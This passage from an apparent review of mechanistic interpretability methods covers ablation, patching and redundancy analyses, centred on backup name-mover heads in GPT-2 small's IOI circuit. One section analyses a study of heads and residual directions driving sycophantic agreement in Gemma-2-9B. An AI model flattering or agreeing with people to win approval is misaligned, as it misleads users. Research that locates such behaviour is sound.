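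Imprecise removal can also lead to the wrong verdict. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that the original procedure did less damage than random removal in two of three cases. By Elazar and colleagues' standard, those cases would provide no evidence that the model uses the property. Two methods that remove information more precisely did not have this problem. One of them, LEACE, removes all linear information about a property while changing the vectors as little as possible. *LIBERTy* (2026) applied LEACE only to medical symptoms, which can simply be absent, whereas it is less clear what should remain after removing a person's occupation.

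### Putting an upper bound on the effect

Most statistical tests in this area are designed to detect an effect. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), for example, counts a property as used only if a probe can find it and removing it causes damage that meets three conditions: the lower end of the damage's confidence interval is above zero, the result remains significant after correction for testing many properties, and the damage exceeds that from removing a random subspace. This is a sensible standard for claiming use, but a property can fail it just because the data are noisy.

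A claim of no effect depends on the upper end of the confidence interval. Suppose that ablating a head on 200 IOI sentences lowers the logit difference by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across sentences. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so the average effect is probably no more than about 4% of GPT-2 small's usual logit difference of 3.56. With only 20 sentences, the same average and standard deviation would give an interval from −0.33 to 0.37. That result is also statistically insignificant, but it leaves room for an effect of 10%.

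The analyst should decide beforehand how small an effect counts as negligible, perhaps by ablating random heads from the same layer. The analyst should then report the largest bound across all the replacements and sets of substitutes, since an average could hide the one condition in which the component mattered.

An average over sentences can mislead in the same way. If removing a head raises the logit difference by 1 on half the sentences and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the head affects every sentence. The KL divergence doesn't cancel this way. When phrase-boundary information was removed from BERT's final layer, with the word visible, the KL divergence was 0.01, the same as for removing random directions.

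### When an unused direction looks causal

An intervention can also make something unused look important. Makelov and colleagues found that this can happen in subspace patching, which replaces only part of a component's activity. To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher changes the vector h from one run so that it matches the vector h′ from another run in that direction only:

patched vector = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

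The patch can change the answer only if the activation along v differs between the two inputs and affects the output. But these two properties can come from unrelated parts of v. Suppose v lies halfway between two perpendicular directions. The activation along the first varies with the input, but this direction is in the null space of all later components, so it is disconnected from the output. The activation along the second could change the output but is the same on every input. Makelov and colleagues call this second direction dormant, although, unlike a dormant backup, it may never become active without an intervention. The difference between the inputs along v comes entirely from the disconnected part, but patching along v also shifts the dormant part, which can change the output.

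They illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. An input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore always x, and only the third unit contributes to it.

Patching a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units, adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit. But replacing both of the first two units with their values from the x = 5 run gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

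Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in MLP layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which had appeared to contribute little to the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer. They patched between sentences with the two names in opposite orders, which should make the model output the wrong name. In the table, a reduction of more than 100% means the model tends to rate the wrong name as more likely than the right one after patching.

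| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP layer 8, everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

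For the residual stream, "null space" means the directions that the name movers' queries can't read. The direction trained in the residual stream works about as well without its null-space part, and patching the whole stream has a similar effect. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't reach the output. Makelov and colleagues found a stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Finding an effective direction is therefore poor evidence that the layer contributes to the task.

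Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly argue that a model's activity naturally varies in directions that later matrices map to zero, so a good direction will often have a null-space part. In the toy network, the third unit carries the whole signal, but its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 with the remainder raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. Makelov and colleagues' test would therefore reject the third unit's direction, even though it is certainly the right one.

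This counterexample is weaker than it looks. The remainder has a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the remainder becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along it gives 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but it weakens it. Even so, rescaling doesn't make the test work in this network, because the misleading direction also gives 5 once its remainder is rescaled. With a single output, every remainder points the same way, so we can't use the toy network to determine whether the test works.

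Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They argue that a search has failed to find the variable if the direction it returns flips only 4.2% of predictions. The logit difference can also fall by half without changing any answer, for instance when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component that shifts the logit difference by half is significant even if it flips no predictions. This seems right for single components, for the same reason that accuracy is a poor measure of the effect of ablating one head.

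Wu and colleagues reproduced the MLP result and agree with Makelov and colleagues that the layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The two groups differ over what to call a direction that affects the output only when someone intervenes. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two useful signals that cancel, which would amount to erasure within one component. They think this unlikely, partly because random weights produce the same effect. An analyst who has judged a component epiphenomenal needn't change that verdict because a subspace patch has an effect, unless patching the whole component also has one or there is separate evidence of cancellation.

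The same reply has an example of the opposite mistake. Wu and colleagues trained a separate direction for the order of the names in each layer 8 head, and none of them flipped any predictions, even in heads 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the signal. A direction trained on the whole attention layer's output succeeded about 48% of the time.

Grant and colleagues show that interventions often push a model's activity outside its natural range. Suppose the natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that mixing coordinates in this way can produce a point outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured how three common intervention methods, including a version of DAS, push activity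 outside its natural range.

Leaving the natural range is harmless if the change falls in the behavioural null space, but it is a problem if the change activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use or alters a behaviour that nobody is measuring. Grant and colleagues demonstrate these problems only in synthetic examples, and they don't claim that the methods they measured give wrong answers. When they added a training term that kept the patched vectors closer to natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter model, DAS was just as accurate. This is some evidence that its success there didn't depend on unnatural values.

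### Connections that serve no purpose

Some connections in a model appear to exist only as side effects. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The direct influence of each input token on each output token is a "virtual weight", the dot product of the input token's embedding with the output token's unembedding vector. The model has about 16.8 million virtual weights, but they are computed from two matrices containing only 2.1 million numbers. The virtual weights therefore can't all vary independently, so making one connection useful changes others.

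One example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to finish with "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has on the prediction makes it worse, but seldom noticeably, because other paths outweigh it. Its effect on the model's output is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

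In another case, two paths cancelled. One internal feature becomes active mainly on line breaks, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks how far along the text is. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and this input falls by almost exactly as much as the direct input rises, so their sum is roughly constant. Someone reading only the direct weights would have misidentified the feature's function.

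Turner and colleagues call a weight "interference" if it is irrelevant or harmful. Only the irrelevant weights are epiphenomenal in the sense used for components, because harmful weights have an effect. Distinguishing the two takes a lot of data, because most individual weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. The researchers took a random sample of weights and averaged each one's effects over a billion tokens.

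Their pruning experiment comes closer to testing for no effect. They expanded the whole model into about 331 million virtual weights and removed the least effective ones together. Removing 45% raised the loss on new text by about 0.00015 nats, and removing 70% raised it by 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Because they removed the weights together, redundancy among those weights can't explain the small change. A few of them could still matter on rare kinds of text that barely affect the average loss. The result also doesn't extend to heads or MLP layers, because a virtual weight is a product of several matrices and can't be deleted from the original model without changing other virtual weights.

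## A worked case: the heads that copy names in GPT-2 small

The IOI circuit is a good case for following the whole procedure because several groups have measured the same heads in different ways. They all find that other heads make up for missing name movers, but they disagree about which heads do this.

### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. At each stage they looked for heads that act directly on some receiver, which could be the final sum or the input to a later head. Their method, path patching, takes four runs of the model for each head and receiver:

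1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and store every head's output.
2. Do the same on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.
3. Run the IOI sentence again with the chosen head's output taken from step 2 and every other head held at its output from step 1. Record what the receiver would get.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

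If the receiver is the final sum, the drop in the logit difference is the head's direct effect. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching head 9.9, 9.6 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

The first three heads give the remaining name an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. The name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the outputs of heads 10.7 and 11.10, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, so these two heads suppress names as reliably as the name movers copy them.

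The next stage was to find what directs the name movers' attention. Four more groups of heads came out of this search.

| Group | Heads | What they do in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first mention |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
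| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from the last position to the second "John", and turn the name movers away from "John" |

The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where that name first occurred. Replacing the heads' outputs so that both signals pointed to "Mary" changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. Reversing only the position signal gave −0.99, and reversing only the name signal gave 1.77, so the position signal matters more.

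### Removing the name movers

Because most groups had several members, Wang and colleagues suspected that they had missed some name movers. When they removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching without the name movers. Head 10.7 now had a positive direct effect, and heads that had contributed slightly before were the main contributors.

Some of these were S-inhibition heads. Of the others, "Interpretability in the Wild" kept the eight whose direct effect exceeded 2% of the logit difference, or about 0.07, and called them backup name movers. The paper describes this choice as arbitrary and says that changing it makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

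The eight heads don't all behave alike. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend to names and copy them much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 prefers the first "John" and mostly raises John's logit, which is unexpected for a backup head. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

### How well the circuit passed its tests

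The 26 heads keep 87% of the model's logit difference when every other head is ablated, falling 0.46 short of the whole model. This is poor evidence that the backups belong in the circuit, because a 13-head version without backups or negative name movers came within about 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference.

The completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, separates the two versions better. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model and the 13-head one did not. But both circuits did about equally badly when they built sets one head at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible. These sets produced gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

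The paper lists four of the hardest sets, and its authors could not interpret the mixture of groups in any of them. All four contain at least one previous-token head and one induction head, but only one contains a backup. The circuit may therefore be missing more substitutes for the heads that detect the repeated name than for the heads that copy the other name, though four sets are too few to be sure.

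To check that each head was necessary, Wang and colleagues also removed the copying heads from the circuit in sequence:

| Head removed, in addition to those above it | Logit difference left |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| 9.9 | 2.26 |
| 10.0 | 1.91 |
| 9.6 | 2.11 |
| 10.10 | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | 0.81 |

The starting value is lower than the 3.10 implied by a gap of 0.46, so the steps are more useful for comparing heads than for calculating shares of 3.56. Six backups account for a larger drop than the three name movers, but because the backups weren't removed first, this sequence doesn't show that they became more important once the name movers had gone. The last two backups, 9.0 and 11.9, each changed the logit difference by only 0.04, even with the other copying heads and the negative name movers removed.

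The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which kept running in all these tests. Removing the first one reverses the model's preference. Removing any one of the other eleven does little, but removing all eleven lowers the logit difference by 4.66, to −1.1. This may reflect redundancy, or the separate drops may add up to most of the total, which averages only 0.42 per layer. The paper plots the separate drops without stating their values, so both explanations remain possible.

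### Where the lost contribution goes

Gong and colleagues measured the direct contributions before and after removing the name movers. Their intact model has a logit difference of 2.57 instead of 3.56. Their use of zero ablation can't explain this discrepancy, since neither figure involves ablation.

The two studies probably got different results because they used different sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged across 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in either order. Gong and colleagues drew four samples of 96 sentences each from a single template in which the right answer is always the first name. Their samples differed from one another by only about 0.08, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.

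| Source of direct contribution | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
| Logit difference | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The name movers supplied nearly all of the logit difference, but removing them reduced it by 11%. The backup heads tripled their contribution, and this increase made up slightly less than half of the compensation. The rest came from the other 133 heads, which went from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

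Those 133 heads include the suppressing heads 10.7 and 11.10. The paper gives only the total change for the group, but McDougall and colleagues estimate that these two heads account for 39% of the repair, which suggests that they also explain much of the change here.

The backups also protected the answer less than their increase of 1.113 suggests. When Gong and colleagues froze the backups at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half as much. Part of the increase was probably rescaling, since they divided each contribution by the σ of its own run. Later heads could also have cancelled some of it, because any extra support for "Mary" from the backups gives head 11.10 more to suppress.

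When they removed the name movers one at a time, the backup heads also took over gradually. The average drop in performance from ablating a backup head rose from 0.046 with no name movers removed to 0.102 with all three removed, while the drop from ablating a random head stayed below 0.02.

### Noising and denoising the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair has an IOI sentence and a version of it with unrelated names. In the table, the noising effect is the denoising effect plus the interaction. The rank is out of all 144 heads.

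| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 10 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 | 143 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 |

Restoring head 9.9 alone in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. An analyst who relied on noising would rank eleven other heads as more important.

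Head 9.6 is affected more. It ranks second by denoising, but by noising it ranks next to the negative name movers, because corrupting it in the clean run improves the answer. The same reversal appeared in the sequence of removals above, where removing 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the negative interactions as backup compensation, but suppression probably explains a large part of them too. In the clean run, corrupting 9.9 leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress, which offsets the loss. The corrupted sentence doesn't contain "Mary", so when 9.9's clean output is restored there, head 10.7 has no earlier "Mary" to attend to and can't suppress it in the usual way. Denoising therefore measures the effect of 9.9 with little suppression from 10.7.

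Two of their other results fit this explanation. Ablating the name movers changes the effect of head 10.7 by about 1.5 and the effects of all eight backups by a total of 1.06. The interaction is also much smaller for head 10.0, which is in layer 10, so only heads in layer 11 can respond to it.

The earlier groups have the opposite pattern:

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by noising |
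|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 1 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.794 | 0.991 | 3 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.254 | 0.706 | 0.960 | 4 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.127 | 0.378 | 0.505 | 6 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 2 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 0.001 | 0.442 | 0.443 | 8 |
| 5.9 | Induction | 0.006 | 0.374 | 0.380 | 9 |
| 5.8 | Induction | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 22 |
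| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 5 |
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | −0.142 | 0.322 | 0.181 | 14 |
| 0.10 | Duplicate-token | −0.012 | 0.184 | 0.172 | 16 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 7 |
| 2.2 | Previous-token | −0.008 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 26 |

Restoring a single S-inhibition or induction head has little effect while the others are still corrupted. But when heads are noised in the clean run, five of the six most important are of these two types.

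When the corrupted sentence only swaps the two names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by noising, including 5.5.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues on the intact model also shows how much the answer depends on detecting the repeated name. They inserted a sentence that repeated the right answer, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Inserting the same sentence about "John" left the logit difference at 3.64, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the drop.

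All of these effects are averages, and they vary widely across sentence pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the average.

### Why removing every head does less damage

Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads reduces performance by 3.68, compared with 4.75 for replacing only those of the circuit's 26 heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing all 144 did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

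Only attention heads can move information between positions. If every head's output comes from a sentence with other names, nothing about "Mary" or "John" reaches the last position, so the logit difference between the two names should be close to zero. If the intact value on these sentences was near 3.56, a drop of 3.68 leaves about −0.1, as expected.

With only the circuit replaced, the other 118 heads still process the real sentence. The logit difference falls by 4.75 to about −1.2, so the model now favours "John". Replacing the 118 heads as well raises the logit difference by about 1.1 and removes that preference. The 4.75 drop therefore consists of the loss of the right answer plus a push towards the wrong one.

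The paper doesn't identify the heads responsible for the push. They may be heads that copy names whether or not the names are repeated. Such heads would tend to copy "John", since it occurs twice and more recently than "Mary", and the S-inhibition heads are no longer there to reduce copying of it.

Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44. By that measure, the circuit keeps about 60% of the logit difference, well below the 87% that Wang and colleagues obtained when they used averages as replacements.

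### Which heads are really backups?

Only some of the eight backups had clearly larger noising effects after Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers.

| Head | What it attends to | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Noising effect without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | "Mary", like a name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | "Mary", like a name mover | 0.257 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
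| 9.0 | "Mary", like a name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | "Mary", like a name mover | 0.309 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | Both names equally | 0.126 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | Both names equally | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 11.2 | Mostly the first "John" | −0.361 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 |
| 9.7 | The second "John" | 0.154 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers hardly change. Over 80% of the total increase comes from heads 10.2 and 11.2, neither of which behaves like a name mover in the intact model. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all eight heads are dormant copies of the name movers.

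Part of the disagreement may be about what "backup" means. To get the label, a head needed a direct effect above 2% after the removal of the name movers, but the effect didn't need to have increased. The effects of heads 10.10 and 10.1 in the last column would pass a threshold of 0.07, even though they are almost the same as before the removal. These heads may be weak name movers that became easier to notice. That explanation can't account for head 9.0, whose effect is slightly negative in both conditions.

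Another difference is that Wang and colleagues measured direct effects, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects. If head 10.10 does write more strongly towards "Mary" once the name movers are gone, head 11.10 would suppress "Mary" more, and the total effect might not change. Head 9.0 has two layers of heads after it, which could hide even more of its increase.

The replacement values are less likely to be the cause. One paper used averages over sentences with unrelated names, and the other used single sentences of the same kind. Both kinds of replacement preserve whatever the name movers write every time they copy a name, and that constant part could be suppressing the backups. Zero ablation removes it, so the backups' effects should rise more under zero ablation. But the average effect of ablating a backup rose from 0.046 to 0.102 under zero ablation, compared with 0.056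 to 0.189 in the table. The two experiments used different sentences, but these results give no sign that zero ablation makes the backups contribute more.

Gong and colleagues found that the backups' contributions grew as a group, but this doesn't settle the matter. In the table, the group average more than triples even though the contributions of three of the eight backups don't change.

The list of eight may also be incomplete. Gong and colleagues selected five likely backup heads using only the intact model, and two of them, 11.1 and 11.6, were not on the list. Removing the name movers raised the five heads' direct contribution by 0.19, compared with 0.05 for similar heads in the same layers. Freezing the five caused a loss of 0.51, compared with 0.13 for the similar heads.

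Measuring each head's direct and total effects on the same sentences, with and without the name movers, would help resolve the dispute. If removing the name movers increases the direct effects of 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 but not their total effects, then these heads respond as backups but later heads cancel the benefit. If neither effect increases, the backup label is wrong for these three heads.

### Classifying the heads

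On present evidence, the groups fall into these classes:

| Heads | Class | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Redundant, but not completely | They contribute about 2.5 directly, and removing them costs 0.28; removing the eight backups as well costs 1.30 |
| 10.2, 10.6, 11.9 | Partly dormant backups | Their effects grow without the name movers |
| 11.2 | Opposing in the intact model, a backup without the name movers | Its effect goes from −0.36 to 0.24 |
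| 9.7 | An ordinary contributor | Its effect is about 0.35 in both conditions |
| 10.1, 10.10 | Small contributors; disputed as backups | Their effects are about 0.1 in both conditions |
| 9.0 | Disputed as a backup | Its effect is close to zero in both conditions |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Opposing | Corrupting them raises the logit difference by 1.25 and 0.83 |
| The 13 earlier heads | Needed only in context | They have noising effects of up to 1.21, but small denoising effects |

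The label "opposing" also depends on context. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated S-inhibition head 8.6, heads 10.7 and 11.10 did half as much harm.

None of the groups is epiphenomenal. Removing the name movers together with the backups shows that the model depends on these two groups. The name movers could easily be mistaken for epiphenomenal when removed alone, because their direct contribution is nine times the effect of removing them.

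Head 9.0 comes closest to being epiphenomenal. It attends to the right name and copies it, and its direct effect was large enough for it to be included in the circuit. Yet corrupting it raises the average logit difference by only 0.024 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.032), less than 1% of the model's average of 3.56. The effect is about as small without the name movers, and it was only 0.04 in the circuit with nearly all of the other copying heads removed.

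The evidence suggests that the model hardly needs 9.0 to choose between the two names in an IOI sentence, but it isn't enough to call the head epiphenomenal. Its denoising effect of 0.076 is small but reliably above zero, and a near-zero average could hide opposite effects on different sentences. Wang and colleagues also found that most of the copying heads affect next-word prediction on repeated sequences of random tokens, so 9.0 may matter for other text.

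## What analyses of other circuits found

The IOI circuit produces one behaviour in one small model, so its backup heads can't show how common redundancy is. Two 2026 studies report extensive redundancy in other models. Their main evidence is that components have a smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects. But if components can substitute for each other, removing them together should do more damage than the sum of removing each alone. In another 2026 study, researchers deleted the circuit they had found in each of four language models, searched for a backup and found none.

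### Sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B

*Gotta Catch them all* tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt described a social situation and gave the model the role of someone who agrees with others out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. The experiment set heads in six layers to zero and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after.

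| Heads removed | Character's motive | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Joint effect ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Warmth | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| Six | Approval | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| Six | Avoiding conflict | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| Ten | Warmth | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| Ten | Approval | 0.035 | 0.052 | 1.48 |
| Ten | Avoiding conflict | 0.048 | 0.061 | 1.27 |

If the six heads compensated for each other, the ratio would be above 1, because they couldn't do so once all six were removed. The low ratios therefore don't support the paper's interpretation that the heads compensate for each other almost entirely.

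KL divergence complicates the comparison further, because the effect of removing two heads can differ from the sum of their separate effects even when neither head responds to the other. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence is proportional to the variance of those changes, so it grows with the square of their size. If removing either of two heads lowers the same logit by 1, removing both has four times the effect of removing one, or twice the sum of the separate effects. If removing the second head raises the logit by 1 instead, the two changes cancel and the joint effect is 0.

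A ratio below 1 could therefore mean that the heads' effects partly cancel. The three pairs that the paper calls strongly redundant fit this explanation. For heads 22.10 and 22.11, the joint effect is 0.004 and the separate effects add up to 0.019. At least one separate effect must be 0.0095 or more, so removing both heads disturbs the predictions less than removing that one alone. A chain would not produce this pattern, because removing both links does as much damage as removing either. These two heads are also in the same layer, so neither can feed the other.

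Ratios above 1 are also hard to interpret. Heads 22.3 and 22.9 have a ratio of 1.74, which the paper attributes to cooperation, but two independent heads that push the predictions the same way can reach a ratio of 2, and ten such heads can reach 10. A signed score, such as the logit difference between an agreeing and a disagreeing reply, would show which heads push in the same direction and which oppose each other.

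The study has better evidence of redundancy in the residual stream. At layer 18, it identified the eight directions that best captured how each character changed the stream. Adding a character's average change along these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour for approval and 86% for warmth, though the warmth result varied greatly between situations. Removing up to 32 directions from a run with the character in place never had more than about 7% of the effect of zeroing the layer's whole output. The inputs to an OR gate behave similarly, since any one of them can turn the output on, but removing one has no effect while another is still on.

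The substitute may be the prompt itself. The experiment removed the directions only at the last token, so later heads could read the description of the character again from earlier positions. A classifier trained on what was left at layer 18 still separated neutral prompts from the others, but it identified which of the three characters was present only about a third of the time, no better than chance. The vector therefore still contained some general sign of sycophancy, but information about the particular character probably had to come from elsewhere.

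The same study found a possible epiphenomenal component, head 26.12. Its attention pattern changed more than any other head's when the model played a character, but removing the head hardly affected the output. According to the paper, the change in attention is a consequence of the model's state and not a cause of its answer. To confirm this, a researcher would have to remove the head together with any components that might substitute for it.

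### Feature triplets in Geneformer

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, the transformer for gene activity data. The units were features from sparse autoencoders instead of heads. Kendiukhov chose eight sets of three features, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. In seven sets, all three features related to the same biological process, such as cell division. The experiment removed them singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, and measured the change in features at layer 17:

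ratio = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

Here d is Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation. The ratio averaged 0.74 for pairs in an earlier study and 0.59 for the seven sets of three. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases with the number of features.

Of 5,000 measured effects, 4,703 were below the sum and seven were above it. As in the sycophancy study, this is more evidence against substitution among the chosen features than for it. Kendiukhov also infers that the model has no logical gates that need several features at once, but AND gates give ratios below 1 too. Chains also give ratios below 1, and each set spans three layers, so its earlier features could act through its later ones.

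The use of Cohen's d may explain the ratios even if the features don't interact. Suppose that removing either of two features changes a later feature by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across cells, so each has a d of 1. If the two effects vary independently, removing both changes the later feature by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of √2. The joint d is 1.41, which is 0.71 of the sum of the individual d values. With three features the ratio is 0.58.

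| Features removed | Measured ratio | Ratio for independent effects |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Three, same process | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Three, two different processes | 0.56 | 0.58 |

This calculation assumes that Kendiukhov divided by the standard deviation of the change. The method is described as a comparison of activations with and without the feature, which leaves the divisor unclear. However, the set that mixed two processes also fits the calculation. If the low ratios came from features doing the same job, this set's ratio should have been closer to 1, but it was lower than those of six of the other seven sets. One mixed set is weak evidence, and the results for the two sets related to metabolism fit less well. In those sets, removing the third feature after the other two added almost nothing (0.006 and 0.012), but if the features were independent, it should have added about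 a third of one feature's own effect. A chain could explain those cases.

Kendiukhov also removed all 4,065 active features in layer 5 one at a time, in 20 cells each. All but eight had a sizeable effect on at least one feature in the three later layers measured. Features with no influence inside the model therefore seem rare. But these effects are on other features, not on the output, so even a feature that affects 2,000 others could be epiphenomenal for a particular prediction.

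### Searching for a backup after deleting the circuit

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked directly for a backup. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should end with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should not. Their score was the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things and events.

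They ranked the connections between components with integrated gradients. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of top-ranked connections that, when restored to the corrupted run, closed at least 85% of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores. It contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in the other three models. They then repeated the search after deleting the whole circuit and, separately, after deleting only the 20 highest-ranked connections.

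The table gives the share of the gap each test recovered. The second column is for the whole model with the 20 connections ablated, and the last two are for the best new circuit the search found.

| Model | Top 20 ablated, rest of the model intact | New circuit after deleting the top 20 | New circuit after deleting the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
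| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.00003 |

The second and third columns are nearly equal because a new circuit can use only what the ablation left working, which was almost nothing. The ablation is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how good the search is. Punzo and colleagues also ablated other sets of 20 connections from the top 200, and these did less damage. Even the most damaging set in each model left 58–74% of the gap.

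This result is good evidence that the 20 connections have no working substitute on these sentences, but weaker evidence that the circuit has no backups at all, because any backup may depend on the same connections. The link from the input to the first MLP layer was among the highest-scoring in the circuit. That layer contributes little directly to the answer but seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. If the link is one of the 20, ablating them gives every later component, including any backup, information about the wrong verb. Deleting the heads that detect the repeated name in the IOI circuit would have a similar effect, because the name movers and their backups both rely on them.

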